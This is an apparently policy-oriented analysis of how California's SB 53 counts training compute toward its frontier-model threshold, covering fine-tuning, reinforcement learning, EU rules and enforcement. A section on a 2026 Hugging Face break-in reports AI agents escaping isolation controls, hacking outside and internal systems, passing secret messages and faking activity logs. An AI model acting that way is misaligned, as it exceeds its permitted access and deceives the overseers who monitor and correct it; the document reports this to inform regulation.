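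In May 2026 Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, that comes to about 4 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold. In June SpaceX announced that it was buying Cursor, according to 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026). In July SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor, as Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. When two companies train a model jointly, neither inherits compute from the other, but they may still have to work out how much each used. Common ownership doesn't settle that, because the Act combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute.

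### When a stranger modifies a developer's model

It is also unclear whether the original developer must publish a new report after an unrelated party substantially modifies its model, a question posed in *More on SB 53*. The developer may not know about the change. If it does, the other party may refuse to provide the information it needs, and people who modify open-weight models can be anonymous. The newsletter raised the concern that the developer could be fined anyway.

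One proposal would have added a sentence stating that modifications by unaffiliated third parties create no new reporting obligations for the original developer. The Legislature did not adopt it, and the enacted text has no equivalent.

The omission matters less than the newsletter suggested, because the duty to report arises only when a frontier developer deploys a model. If a stranger downloads A's weights, changes them and publishes the result, the stranger has deployed the modified version. A deployed only the original model and has already reported on it.

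The answer changes if A distributes the modified version itself. Many developers fine-tune a model on examples that a customer uploads, then run the customized model for that customer. Because the developer does the training and provides the result, it would have difficulty arguing that an outsider made the change, even though the customer chose the data. Most such jobs are too small to be a substantial modification, but a large one might require a new report. A might also need a new report if it took an improved version that someone else had published and offered it on its own platform.

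The incident reporting rule is less clear. A frontier developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and a copy altered by someone else might still count as one of A's models, especially if the change was slight. One type of incident is unauthorized modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury, but a modification that A's license allows isn't unauthorized. If the altered copy causes a catastrophe, A would have to consider whether its release materially contributed to the harm. A cautious developer that learned of such a case would probably report it.

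Before releasing a model, a large frontier developer also has to consider how others might modify it. Deployment includes making a model available for "modification", and catastrophic risk includes risk from deployment, so a large developer that publishes weights should assess what others could foreseeably do with them. This duty applies at release and does not require the developer to track every copy afterward.

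### The thresholds in SB 1047

SB 1047 had explicit rules for modified models, which legislators changed several times. Under the June 5, 2024 version (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB1047*, 2024), a fine-tuned model no longer counted as a "derivative" of the original if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original training compute. The main duties applied only to non-derivative models.

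In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi welcomed the change but disliked other amendments. The original developer stayed responsible for modifications below 25%, because it had done most of the work, and above that responsibility passed to the company that modified the model. That version of SB 1047 also required a developer that made fine-tuning possible to give others enough information to tell whether they had reached 25%, which in practice meant disclosing the original training compute. SB 53 has no such requirement, which is one reason full inheritance would be so awkward for a company that builds on a model whose total training compute is undisclosed.

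By July 2024, SB 1047 used a fixed threshold, under which a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became a separate covered model (Orrick, 2024). The August amendments added a minimum cost of $10 million, which no agency could change. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amendments also required a company to do all 3 × 10^25 operations itself. A company that downloaded an open model would not have to count the unknown amount of fine-tuning others might already have done. Calvin expected common-law rules to stop companies from deliberately splitting a run between them.

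The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that went to the governor, contains both conditions. It also defined "developer", a term SB 53 leaves undefined, as a person who either trained a model with enough computing power or fine-tuned an existing covered model beyond the threshold.

But the fine-tuning rule applied only if the original model was itself a covered model, meaning it was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. If B added 6 × 10^25 operations to A's model of 8 × 10^25, the rule would not have applied, because A's model was below the threshold. B would have been a developer only if A's operations counted as part of B's own training, and the definition didn't provide for that. So SB 1047 probably had the same gap that SB 53 has on the split reading.

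The final version also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It classified a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition meant that a copy fine-tuned for $5 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one.

### The European one-third rule

The European Union uses a proportion, as the June version of SB 1047 did. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to its model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model, including work others do on its behalf. Different rules apply when an unrelated company makes the changes.

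That company becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the European Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute as an "indicative criterion" for such a change, so other evidence could also matter. The Commission writes in its FAQ that companies will become providers this way only in exceptional circumstances.

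According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the new provider's obligations cover only the modification, so it can add to the original documentation instead of recreating it. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must meet the stricter obligations for such models.

The explicit rules give different results for the four cases. The table assumes that B's work meets SB 1047's cost conditions wherever the number of operations is large enough.

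| A's operations | B's operations | B's share of A's compute | B responsible under the June 2024 bill? | Under the final SB 1047? | Under the EU guidelines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^23 | 0.03% | No | No | No |
| 8 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 75% | Only if A's operations also count toward 10^26 | Probably not | Yes |
| 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 300% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 20% | No | Yes | No |

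None of the three rules applies to the start-up. Only the EU guidelines clearly make someone responsible for the model that passed 10^26 operations through two companies' combined training. They would also treat Cursor as a provider if Composer 2.5 is a general-purpose model, because Cursor's own training used more than five times as much compute as the training of the Kimi base model.

The Commission had considered something close to full inheritance. Under a draft from April 2025, a company that modified a model could become the provider of a model with systemic risk even if the original model posed none. According to MHC's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, this applied only if the company knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that the original training and the modification together exceeded the 10^25 threshold. A similar condition in California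 would remove much of the unfairness of full inheritance, because a start-up would not have to account for compute that A had kept secret.

Orrick points out that the Commission's one-third rule does not specify whether several small modifications add up, and advises companies to keep a running total in case they do. The Commission also did not say who is responsible for changes below one third. Orrick infers that it is usually the original provider, unless the other company markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. Since the AI Act doesn't require a company that modifies a model to tell the original provider anything, Orrick recommends that providers use their contracts to require prompt notice of modifications, audit rights and compensation for any fines.

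A proportional rule also allows more additional training as the original model grows. For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, a third is 3 × 10^25, the same as SB 1047's fixed number. For the start-up's base model of 3 × 10^26 operations, a third is 10^26, which is California's threshold for an entire frontier model. A company could add almost that much training and still fall short of the EU's indicative criterion.

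## How heavy use of reinforcement learning changes which models are covered

A company that trains its own model from start to finish counts only its own operations, but it has to know how much reinforcement learning (RL) it will do. When RL took only a few percent of training compute, a developer could judge from pre-training alone whether a model would cross the threshold. But some models now use more compute after pre-training than during it.

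### How much compute developers use for RL

DeepSeek published unusually exact training figures for R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. In a *Nature* paper that September, it reported using 147,000 chip-hours after pre-training. Pre-training the base model, DeepSeek-V3, had taken about 2.66 million hours on the same kind of chip, so the later work added about 5.5%.

Most of those hours, 101,000, went into R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained with RL alone. DeepSeek trained R1 from the base model, not from R1-Zero's weights, but used R1-Zero to help produce training examples. That makes R1-Zero a kind of teacher, and a teacher's training probably doesn't count toward California's total. Training R1 itself took 41,000 hours, 1.5% of the pre-training time.

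Outsiders had guessed much higher. Epoch AI's database gave 6.1 × 10^23 operations for R1's RL, about 18% of its figure for the base model. But even if every one of the 147,000 hours had run at the chip's full 16-bit speed, the result would be lower:

147,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 5.3 × 10^23

At a more realistic 40% utilization, the figure would be about 2 × 10^23, a third of the estimate. Estimates of RL compute for models whose developers publish nothing could be at least as far off.

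The share has grown since then. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had increased its RL compute by another order of magnitude for its o3 model, but gave no total. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart with about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2 puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pre-training cost. Cursor's 2026 models, which are built on another developer's base model, have the highest shares.

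The next table shows how large a base run could be before a model with the same proportions passed 10^26 operations.

| Model | Later training compared with pre-training | Base run at which the total reaches 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | 5.5% | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | More than 10% | At most 9.1 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | About equal | 5 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2 | About 3 times | 2.5 × 10^25 |
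| Composer 2.5 | About 5.7 times | 1.5 × 10^25 |

These ratios differ widely, though they are only roughly comparable. DeepSeek measured chip time and cost, xAI's chart had no scale, and Cursor's figures include continued pre-training as well as RL. At R1's ratio, RL pushes a model over the threshold only if pre-training has already come within about 5% of it. At Composer 2's ratio, RL can do so for any model whose base run took between 2.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

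RL probably did not change the legal status of any model in the table. The DeepSeek and Cursor models appear to be well below the threshold even counting all their later training. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, so its pre-training would have passed 10^26 even if it made up only half the total. No developer has said publicly that RL pushed a model over the threshold.

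### A model that crosses the line during RL

When duties begin depends on what the developer intends to do as well as what it has done. For example, a company with $600 million in revenue last year and no other large models might plan a base run of 6 × 10^25 operations and RL of 2.5 × 10^25, including generation and scoring. The planned total is 8.5 × 10^25, so the company is not a frontier developer when training starts.

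| Date | Event | Operations so far | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 11 | The base run begins | 0 | Not covered |
| March 22 | The base run ends | 6 × 10^25 | Not covered |
| April 5 | RL begins | 6 × 10^25 | Not covered |
| May 17 | Planned RL ends; executives approve another 2.5 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^25 | The company becomes a large frontier developer |
| June 11 | RL passes the threshold | 10^26 | The model becomes a frontier model |
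| June 28 | RL ends | 1.1 × 10^26 | No change |
| August 3 | The company releases the model | 1.1 × 10^26 | It must have published a transparency report |

On May 17 the company starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier developer. From that day it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the whistleblower rules protect its safety staff. It also needs a published frontier AI framework. SB 53 sets no grace period for writing one, and in less than four weeks the company will have a frontier model that the framework applies to.

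It is harder to determine when the duty to report incidents begins. The duty covers incidents involving a developer's "frontier models," defined as models that were "trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, an incident on June 1 would not count, because the model had not yet passed that threshold. But the Act also refers to a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which only makes sense if an unfinished model can be a frontier model. A cautious company would therefore report incidents from May 17 onward.

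The duty to report safety incidents applies before the model is released. If the company's engineers start using the model for their own work in July, the company must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only the transparency report depends on deployment, so the public may not learn about the model until two months after it crossed the compute threshold.

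A company can also cross the threshold unintentionally. During RL on hard problems, models often learn to write longer chains of reasoning, so each attempt takes more compute as training goes on. If the company plans for attempts averaging 10,000 tokens and the average turns out to be 17,000, the same number of attempts uses about 4.25 × 10^25 operations instead of 2.5 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.025 × 10^26. The company becomes a frontier developer when it passes the threshold, even if no one notices, because the definition covers compute it "has used." The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the company discovers the incident, even if it doesn't yet know that the law applies.

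Many developers decide how long to continue RL by watching the results. A developer that plans to "continue until scores stop improving, up to 5 × 10^25 operations" may intend to cross the threshold only if scores keep improving, and the Legislature did not say whether such a conditional intention is enough. The EU's AI Act avoids some of this uncertainty by requiring a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold or learning that it will meet it. A company near California's threshold would do best to keep a running total of its compute during RL and write its framework before it needs one.

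### One base model and many releases

Each model that a company builds on a shared base has its own compute total, as with products A and B in the earlier example. With heavy RL, how a company organizes its releases starts to affect which models are covered as much as the amount of training does.

A company with a base model of 7 × 10^25 operations might put 2.5 × 10^25 into RL for each yearly release. If it starts from the base model every time, each release totals 9.5 × 10^25 and none is a frontier model. If it continues from the previous release, the second one reaches 1.2 × 10^26. Going back to the base model is a normal engineering choice, and Cursor did so for Composer 2.5. The new release doesn't have to lose everything the old one learned, because the old one can generate training data for it.

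DeepSeek's paper on DeepSeek-V3.2 describes using RL to train separate specialist models from the same base model, in fields such as mathematics and programming. The specialists then generated data for training the final model. If a similar project used 7 × 10^25 operations for the base, 10^25 for each of five specialists and 5 × 10^24 for the final stage, it would use 1.25 × 10^26 in all. But the final model descends only from the base, so its total would be 7.5 × 10^25, plus whatever part of the data generation a court decided to include.

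If the company had averaged the specialists' weights instead of distilling them, all their RL would count, and the merged model's total would be 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Both methods pass on skills from the same RL, but only averaging makes the result a frontier model. Any rule that counts only the compute used to produce a model's weights has this weakness. Counting the compute behind the model's skills would mean including its teachers' training, which creates difficulties for small distilled models.

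### Capable models below the line

Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote on X in December 2026 that "most of the Claude models we released this year" used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. His statement is the clearest evidence so far that a model can be among the most capable in the world and still fall below the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) dates the statement to December 4 and adds that some of the models used considerably less. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more compute.

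*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed to a follow-up post in which McCandlish clarified that the figure includes RL and other post-training. The original statement might have meant little if it had covered only pre-training.

McCandlish did not give a total for any model or explain how Anthropic counts. "Including RL" could mean only the weight updates, or also the generation of attempts that Anthropic later discarded. In the earlier example of a model with heavy RL, the broader reading raised the total from 9.6 × 10^25 to 1.44 × 10^26. So Anthropic might count a model as below the threshold when California would count it as above. For the models that used "considerably less," the method probably makes no difference.

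McCandlish also did not say which models were below the threshold. In the LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of AI models, guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 through 4.8 were below it, and possibly Opus 5.0. He thought that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, had used more than 10^26 operations, which is consistent with McCandlish's use of the word "most".

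The statement also led Nesov to revise an earlier estimate. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens per parameter. The new guess is about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. The standard formula gives these totals for pre-training:

Earlier guess: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^26

New guess: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

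If the new guess is right, an informed outsider's earlier estimate was about four times too high. These models would also have received limited RL, because a model with 7.3 × 10^25 operations of pre-training can take at most 2.7 × 10^25 more, or 37% of its pre-training compute, before it reaches the threshold. Anthropic's RL compute relative to pre-training would then be well below Cursor's, at least for the models under the threshold.

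SB 53 still applies to Anthropic as long as one of its models is above the compute threshold. The law doesn't require a transparency report for a Claude model below the threshold, although Anthropic publishes system cards for its models. But a company whose models are all as efficient as Anthropic's smaller ones could sell some of the most capable systems in the world without being a frontier developer. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though Anthropic can't see their figures.

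### Compute that goes to users

The compute a finished model uses to generate answers does not count toward the threshold, however large the total. A model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters needs about 8 × 10^11 operations to generate a token, so it performs 10^26 operations in generating 1.25 × 10^14 tokens, or 25 billion answers of 5,000 tokens each.

The same computation may count toward the threshold during training but not after release. If a developer has a model make 16 attempts at a programming problem during RL, the compute for those attempts probably counts. It does not count if a customer submits the problem after release and the product makes 16 attempts and returns the best one. Both methods can produce better programs, so a developer just under the threshold could do less RL and let the model work longer on each question, although each use would then cost the customer more.

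A developer can also train on answers it has already given to customers. Cursor did this in 2025 with its autocomplete feature, using RL on whether programmers accepted each suggestion. Autocomplete is too narrow to be a foundation model, but a company could train a general assistant the same way. The compute used to update the model would count toward the threshold, but the compute used to generate the original answers probably would not, because the company would have generated them for its customers anyway. That reasoning doesn't apply to extra attempts that the product makes to collect training data and never shows the customer.

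Developers can also improve models by using AI for research, and SB 53 doesn't count the compute this takes. A company may run thousands of agents to look for better training methods, but the agents produce ideas and code rather than the weights of the next model. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects progress could speed up as AI does more of this research, even if training runs hardly grow. A developer could then use far more compute to find an efficient method than to train a model with it, and only the training compute would count toward the threshold.

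### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to target it. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were taking part in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

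OpenAI did not have to report the break-in to the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). He could have meant that the models had used too little compute or that the event was not a critical safety incident.

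Snow almost certainly meant the definition of an incident. The statement was about reporting, and a spokesperson for the same office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." That explanation would be irrelevant if the models had been too small for the law to cover. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage from the break-in, which rules out three of the four kinds of incident.

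It is harder to say whether the episode fits the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The evaluation group METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, although Mission Local describes it as exempting all evaluations. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The definition also requires that the deception demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the state could argue that this episode did not. That is a matter of judgment, and one could reasonably disagree with Snow's answer.

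At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local takes "thresholds" to mean the level of threat that requires a report. If she meant compute, her remark would conflict with the outside estimates from October 2025, which put a few models already above 10^26 operations.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in, which also suggests that compute was not the obstacle. SB 1047 had the same threshold of 10^26 operations and added a minimum training cost, so it would most likely have missed the models too if they had been below that threshold. Wiener's claim makes sense only if the difference lies in what each bill required of companies whose models it covered.

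According to IT之家, McCandlish instead said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This may be true of some of the models involved, since OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train them. But SB 53 requires a report only if the model is above the threshold and the incident is of a kind listed in the law. Lowering the threshold would satisfy only the first condition, so on the state's reading OpenAI still would not have had to report the incident.

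California's review of its AI safety laws calls for changes on both points. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the announcement of November 18, says it follows dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The Government Operations Agency, which wrote the review after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, recommends expanding incident reporting, which would address the gap that Snow described. It also recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage of training. The standards would cover developers whose models never pass 10^26 operations, and the testing would start before the release that triggers SB 53's transparency report.

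Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed.

### Whether a cumulative count still works

People criticized compute thresholds before RL took up a large share of training. In a September 2024 Associated Press article, Yacine Jernite, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, said the measure was already becoming obsolete because developers were getting more out of smaller models. Jernite also pointed out that a widely used product can do harm without much training compute. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, agreed that regulators should be nimble but saw some of the opposition as an attempt to avoid any regulation.

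SB 53 counts compute from all stages of training, which addresses one version of the criticism. If it counted only pre-training, a model with Composer 2's proportions could be trained with almost 4 × 10^26 operations in total and stay below the threshold.

Some proposed alternatives account for RL less well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that labs use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on RL, although RL is the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A developer could double a model's total compute through RL without changing its pretraining loss.

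The cumulative count does not adjust for better algorithms. In the discussion that backslashN started, Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a company using those methods could build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, which would equal the threshold but not exceed it. Another small improvement in efficiency would put such a model clearly below the threshold.

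backslashN saw the news as very bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov was less pessimistic because, even with the new methods, matching Fable 5.0 would take about 10^26 operations, and matching a stronger model would take more. Nesov also expected Anthropic's next very large model to use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in pre-training, fifteen times the California threshold. If so, SB 53 will still cover the largest new models, however efficient smaller ones become.

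According to the findings in AGORA's copy of the Act, the Legislature wanted to track "the very most advanced" systems. Counting operations identifies the largest training runs, but McCandlish's statement indicates that the size of a training run is becoming a less reliable guide to how advanced the model is. The count also treats every operation alike, so 10^25 operations used to teach a model to find software vulnerabilities add as much to the total as 10^25 used to train it for customer service.

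The governor's working group thought compute might work best as an easy initial filter for finding companies that deserve a closer look. Such a filter can catch some harmless models without doing much damage, since a small developer that SB 53 covers unnecessarily has to publish a short report. Missing dangerous models is worse because nobody then examines them more closely. *Trust but Verify* describes the Act's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy, but the Act requires no such evidence from a company whose models all stay below the threshold. If most of one leading developer's models in 2026 did stay below it, the filter is already missing systems that the Legislature wanted information about.

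## Who can check the count and how the definition may change

Each company estimates its model's training compute, chooses which operations to include, and decides from the total whether SB 53 applies to it. No California agency calculates the total. A company that concludes it is below 10^26 operations doesn't have to notify the state or explain its method.

### What developers disclose

A company above the threshold doesn't have to publish its total either. Its transparency report must cover such things as the model's release date and intended uses and, if the company is a large frontier developer, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, but it can leave out training compute. Readers can't infer from a published report that a model is above the threshold, because companies such as Anthropic also publish system cards for smaller models.

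Some information goes only to the state. The public can't use the California Public Records Act to obtain incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, or whistleblower reports, according to the bill summary in a copy hosted by the law firm Sidley.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep records of their compute. In AGORA's copy of the law, a developer that redacts a published document, for instance to protect a trade secret, must keep the unredacted information for five years. That duty doesn't cover a compute total the developer never had to publish. The gap matters most for reinforcement learning, because a company that deletes its logs may later be unable to show how many rollouts it generated and discarded.

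Earlier proposals would have made the count easier to check. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, and SB 1047 would have placed duties on companies that supply computing power as well as on developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that SB 53 imposes duties only on developers. A cloud company's invoices would be good independent evidence of how long a customer's chips ran, but SB 53 doesn't require the company to keep or report them.

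### What the Attorney General could use

The Attorney General can get evidence that isn't available to the public, because California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments subpoena records and witnesses during an investigation, before they file a lawsuit. To check a count, the Attorney General would want the model's active parameter count, the number of tokens in each training stage, the chip logs and the cloud invoices. An expert could then calculate the total from both the model data and the hardware records.

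In court, the Attorney General would normally have to show that the total was more likely than not above 10^26. How hard this is depends on what the two sides dispute. In the earlier RL example, the total is 9.6 × 10^25 operations if the developer counts only updates to the weights, and 1.28 × 10^26 if it also counts all the rollouts. Both sides could accept every number in that calculation and argue only about what "computing for" RL means. If they disagreed about whether the chips ran at 35% or 45% of their peak speed, the case would depend on measurements and expert testimony.

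The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the Attorney General would also have to prove revenue above $500 million. Most companies that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations have that much revenue or investors who expect it, but a well-funded start-up could pass the compute threshold years before the revenue threshold.

The ban on false statements would add little. It covers statements about catastrophic risk, which may not include a wrong compute figure. It also binds only frontier developers, so the Attorney General would have to prove the true count before using it against a company with no other model above the threshold. The Act exempts false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exemption for failing to publish a required report. A court could still treat an honest counting error as less severe when it sets the penalty.

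As of early December 2026, no enforcement action or official guidance appears to have interpreted the counting rule, so a company has to rely on its own lawyers to decide whether discarded rollouts count. The California Department of Technology reprints the rule on its website without explaining it. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which runs the portal described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, receives reports about incidents and internal risk, not compute totals.

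### Whistleblowers, auditors and outside estimates

An employee could tell the Attorney General that a company has left part of its training out of the count. But SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who run the training cluster may not qualify, though they know far more about the count. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

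Even a safety employee takes a risk in reporting an undercount. The new protections bind only frontier developers, so they don't cover the employee if the company turns out to be below the threshold. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is safer to rely on. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency and has reasonable cause to believe the law was broken.

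From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly report on the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the information to be anonymous and aggregated, and bars it from compromising trade secrets. The public might learn that employees had complained about compute totals, but probably not which model they meant.

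Outside auditors may also become able to check a developer's compute total, if they have access to its training records. According to the Governor of California, two new state laws set up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models for safety (SB 813) and a state registry of auditors who check compliance with state law (AB 1405). At the federal level, a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). However, a company that considers itself below the threshold has little reason to ask an auditor to confirm it.

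Without access to records, outsiders have to estimate, and their estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or four, as with the guesses about DeepSeek-R1 and Claude described earlier. If an estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, it has to exceed 3 × 10^26 before the whole plausible range lies above the threshold:

3 × 10^26 ÷ 3 = 10^26

The whole range lies under the threshold only if the central estimate is below about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. If the range includes the threshold, the estimate can't settle a model's status, though it might give the Attorney General a reason to ask for records. Reinforcement learning makes estimates less reliable because outsiders can get some idea of a model's size from its speed and price, but can learn little from the finished model about how many attempts it made during training.

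### The Department of Technology's review

The Legislature expected the definitions to become outdated. Section 22757.14 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, with the first report due on January 1, 2027. The counting rule is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the department can recommend rewriting it or defining the terms "material" or "the developer" in it. The required review does not cover the phrase "substantially modified version", which appears in the reporting duties.

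The department can only recommend changes, and the Legislature would have to pass a bill to make them. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a common alternative, in which lawmakers write a general definition and let an agency issue and update a more detailed one. An agency regulation generally can't override a statute but can clarify it. SB 53 would have worked much like this if legislators hadn't removed the Attorney General's power to redefine its scope. With that power, the Attorney General could have settled by regulation whether rollouts count.

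If the Legislature passed a new statute in 2027, it would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, but two-thirds of each house could vote to make it effective immediately.

The Department of Technology invited comments on all three definitions through an online form until the end of May 2026 and planned information sessions on how to submit comments. It told people not to include confidential or proprietary information and warned that it might publish responses with the submitters' names. Developers treat the amount of RL they do as a trade secret, so the department was unlikely to get the figures it needed to judge how much the treatment of rollouts matters.

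As of early December 2026, no submissions about fine-tuning or RL appear to have been published. The comment period ended before the Hugging Face break-in in July and before Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the year's Claude models were below 10^26 operations. The department can still consider both, because the statute requires it to assess recent developments.

The department's report did not appear to be public in early December either, less than a month before the deadline. In August, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of required reports, listed the due date but no filing.

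### How the review criteria fit the counting rule

The department must aim for definitions that let a company determine its status early, that are simple to apply, and that someone other than the developer can verify. These three aims directly affect how to count compute. The department must also consider stakeholder comments and thresholds in federal and international rules.

Counting every stage makes it harder for a developer to tell early whether it will cross the threshold, because it can plan its pre-training compute but may extend reinforcement learning or discard more attempts than it expected. The current law partly solves this by covering intended compute, so a developer can determine its status from its planned compute, but the plan can change.

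The next table compares possible measures against these criteria.

| Measure | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders verify it? | Reflects RL? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training operations | Yes | Yes | Roughly, from model size and data | No |
| All updates to the weights | Mostly | Fairly | Only with the developer's records | In part |
| All stages, with all rollouts | Only as a budget | No | Partly, from chip logs and invoices | Yes |
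| Tests of capability | No | No | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, through its effects |

Counting only pre-training compute is the simplest option and can be determined earliest, but it would let a developer do unlimited RL without approaching the threshold. Once RL counts, simplicity and verifiability also conflict. A rule that counted only updates would be easier to calculate from the standard formula, but an outside checker with only an invoice for chip time could more easily estimate the total for generation, scoring and updates, because the invoice covers all three together.

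The department could recommend a compromise in which developers count the updates and add a fixed allowance for rollouts. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter and training on it takes about 6. If a model generates k tokens for every token it trains on, the compute for both, relative to the updates alone, is:

(6 + 2k) ÷ 6 = 1 + k/3

The model in the earlier example generates k = 4 tokens for each one it trains on, so adding generation to its updates raises its RL compute from 2.4 × 10^25 operations to 5.6 × 10^25. If a standard allowance assumed k = 4 for every developer, none would have to track discarded attempts. But a developer that trained on every attempt would have a true k of 1 and use only 3.2 × 10^25 operations, so the allowance would overstate its RL compute by 75%. The allowance would also leave out most of the compute of a developer that kept one attempt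 in a hundred, and would give companies a reason to move work from updates into generation.

A smaller change would help more. The Legislature could keep the broad count, list what it includes and excludes, as the European Commission did, and accept a documented estimate within a stated margin. Companies near the threshold would still have to estimate their compute, but they would all use the same definition.

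### Lowering the threshold

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that sets the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's figure. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in October 2026 that the draft would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). But he said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

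The arithmetic gives his objection some force. A start-up with 1,000 Blackwell Ultra chips running at 40% of their 8-bit peak could reach the lower figure in about two months:

10^25 ÷ (1,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

Cursor's own share of the training for Composer 2.5, roughly 3.4 × 10^25 operations by the earlier estimate, would also be well above it. The burden on a small company would depend on what the law requires of companies below a given size. A revenue condition like the one SB 53 attaches to its heavier duties would exempt most start-ups, though not the successful ones that Sacks may have had in mind.

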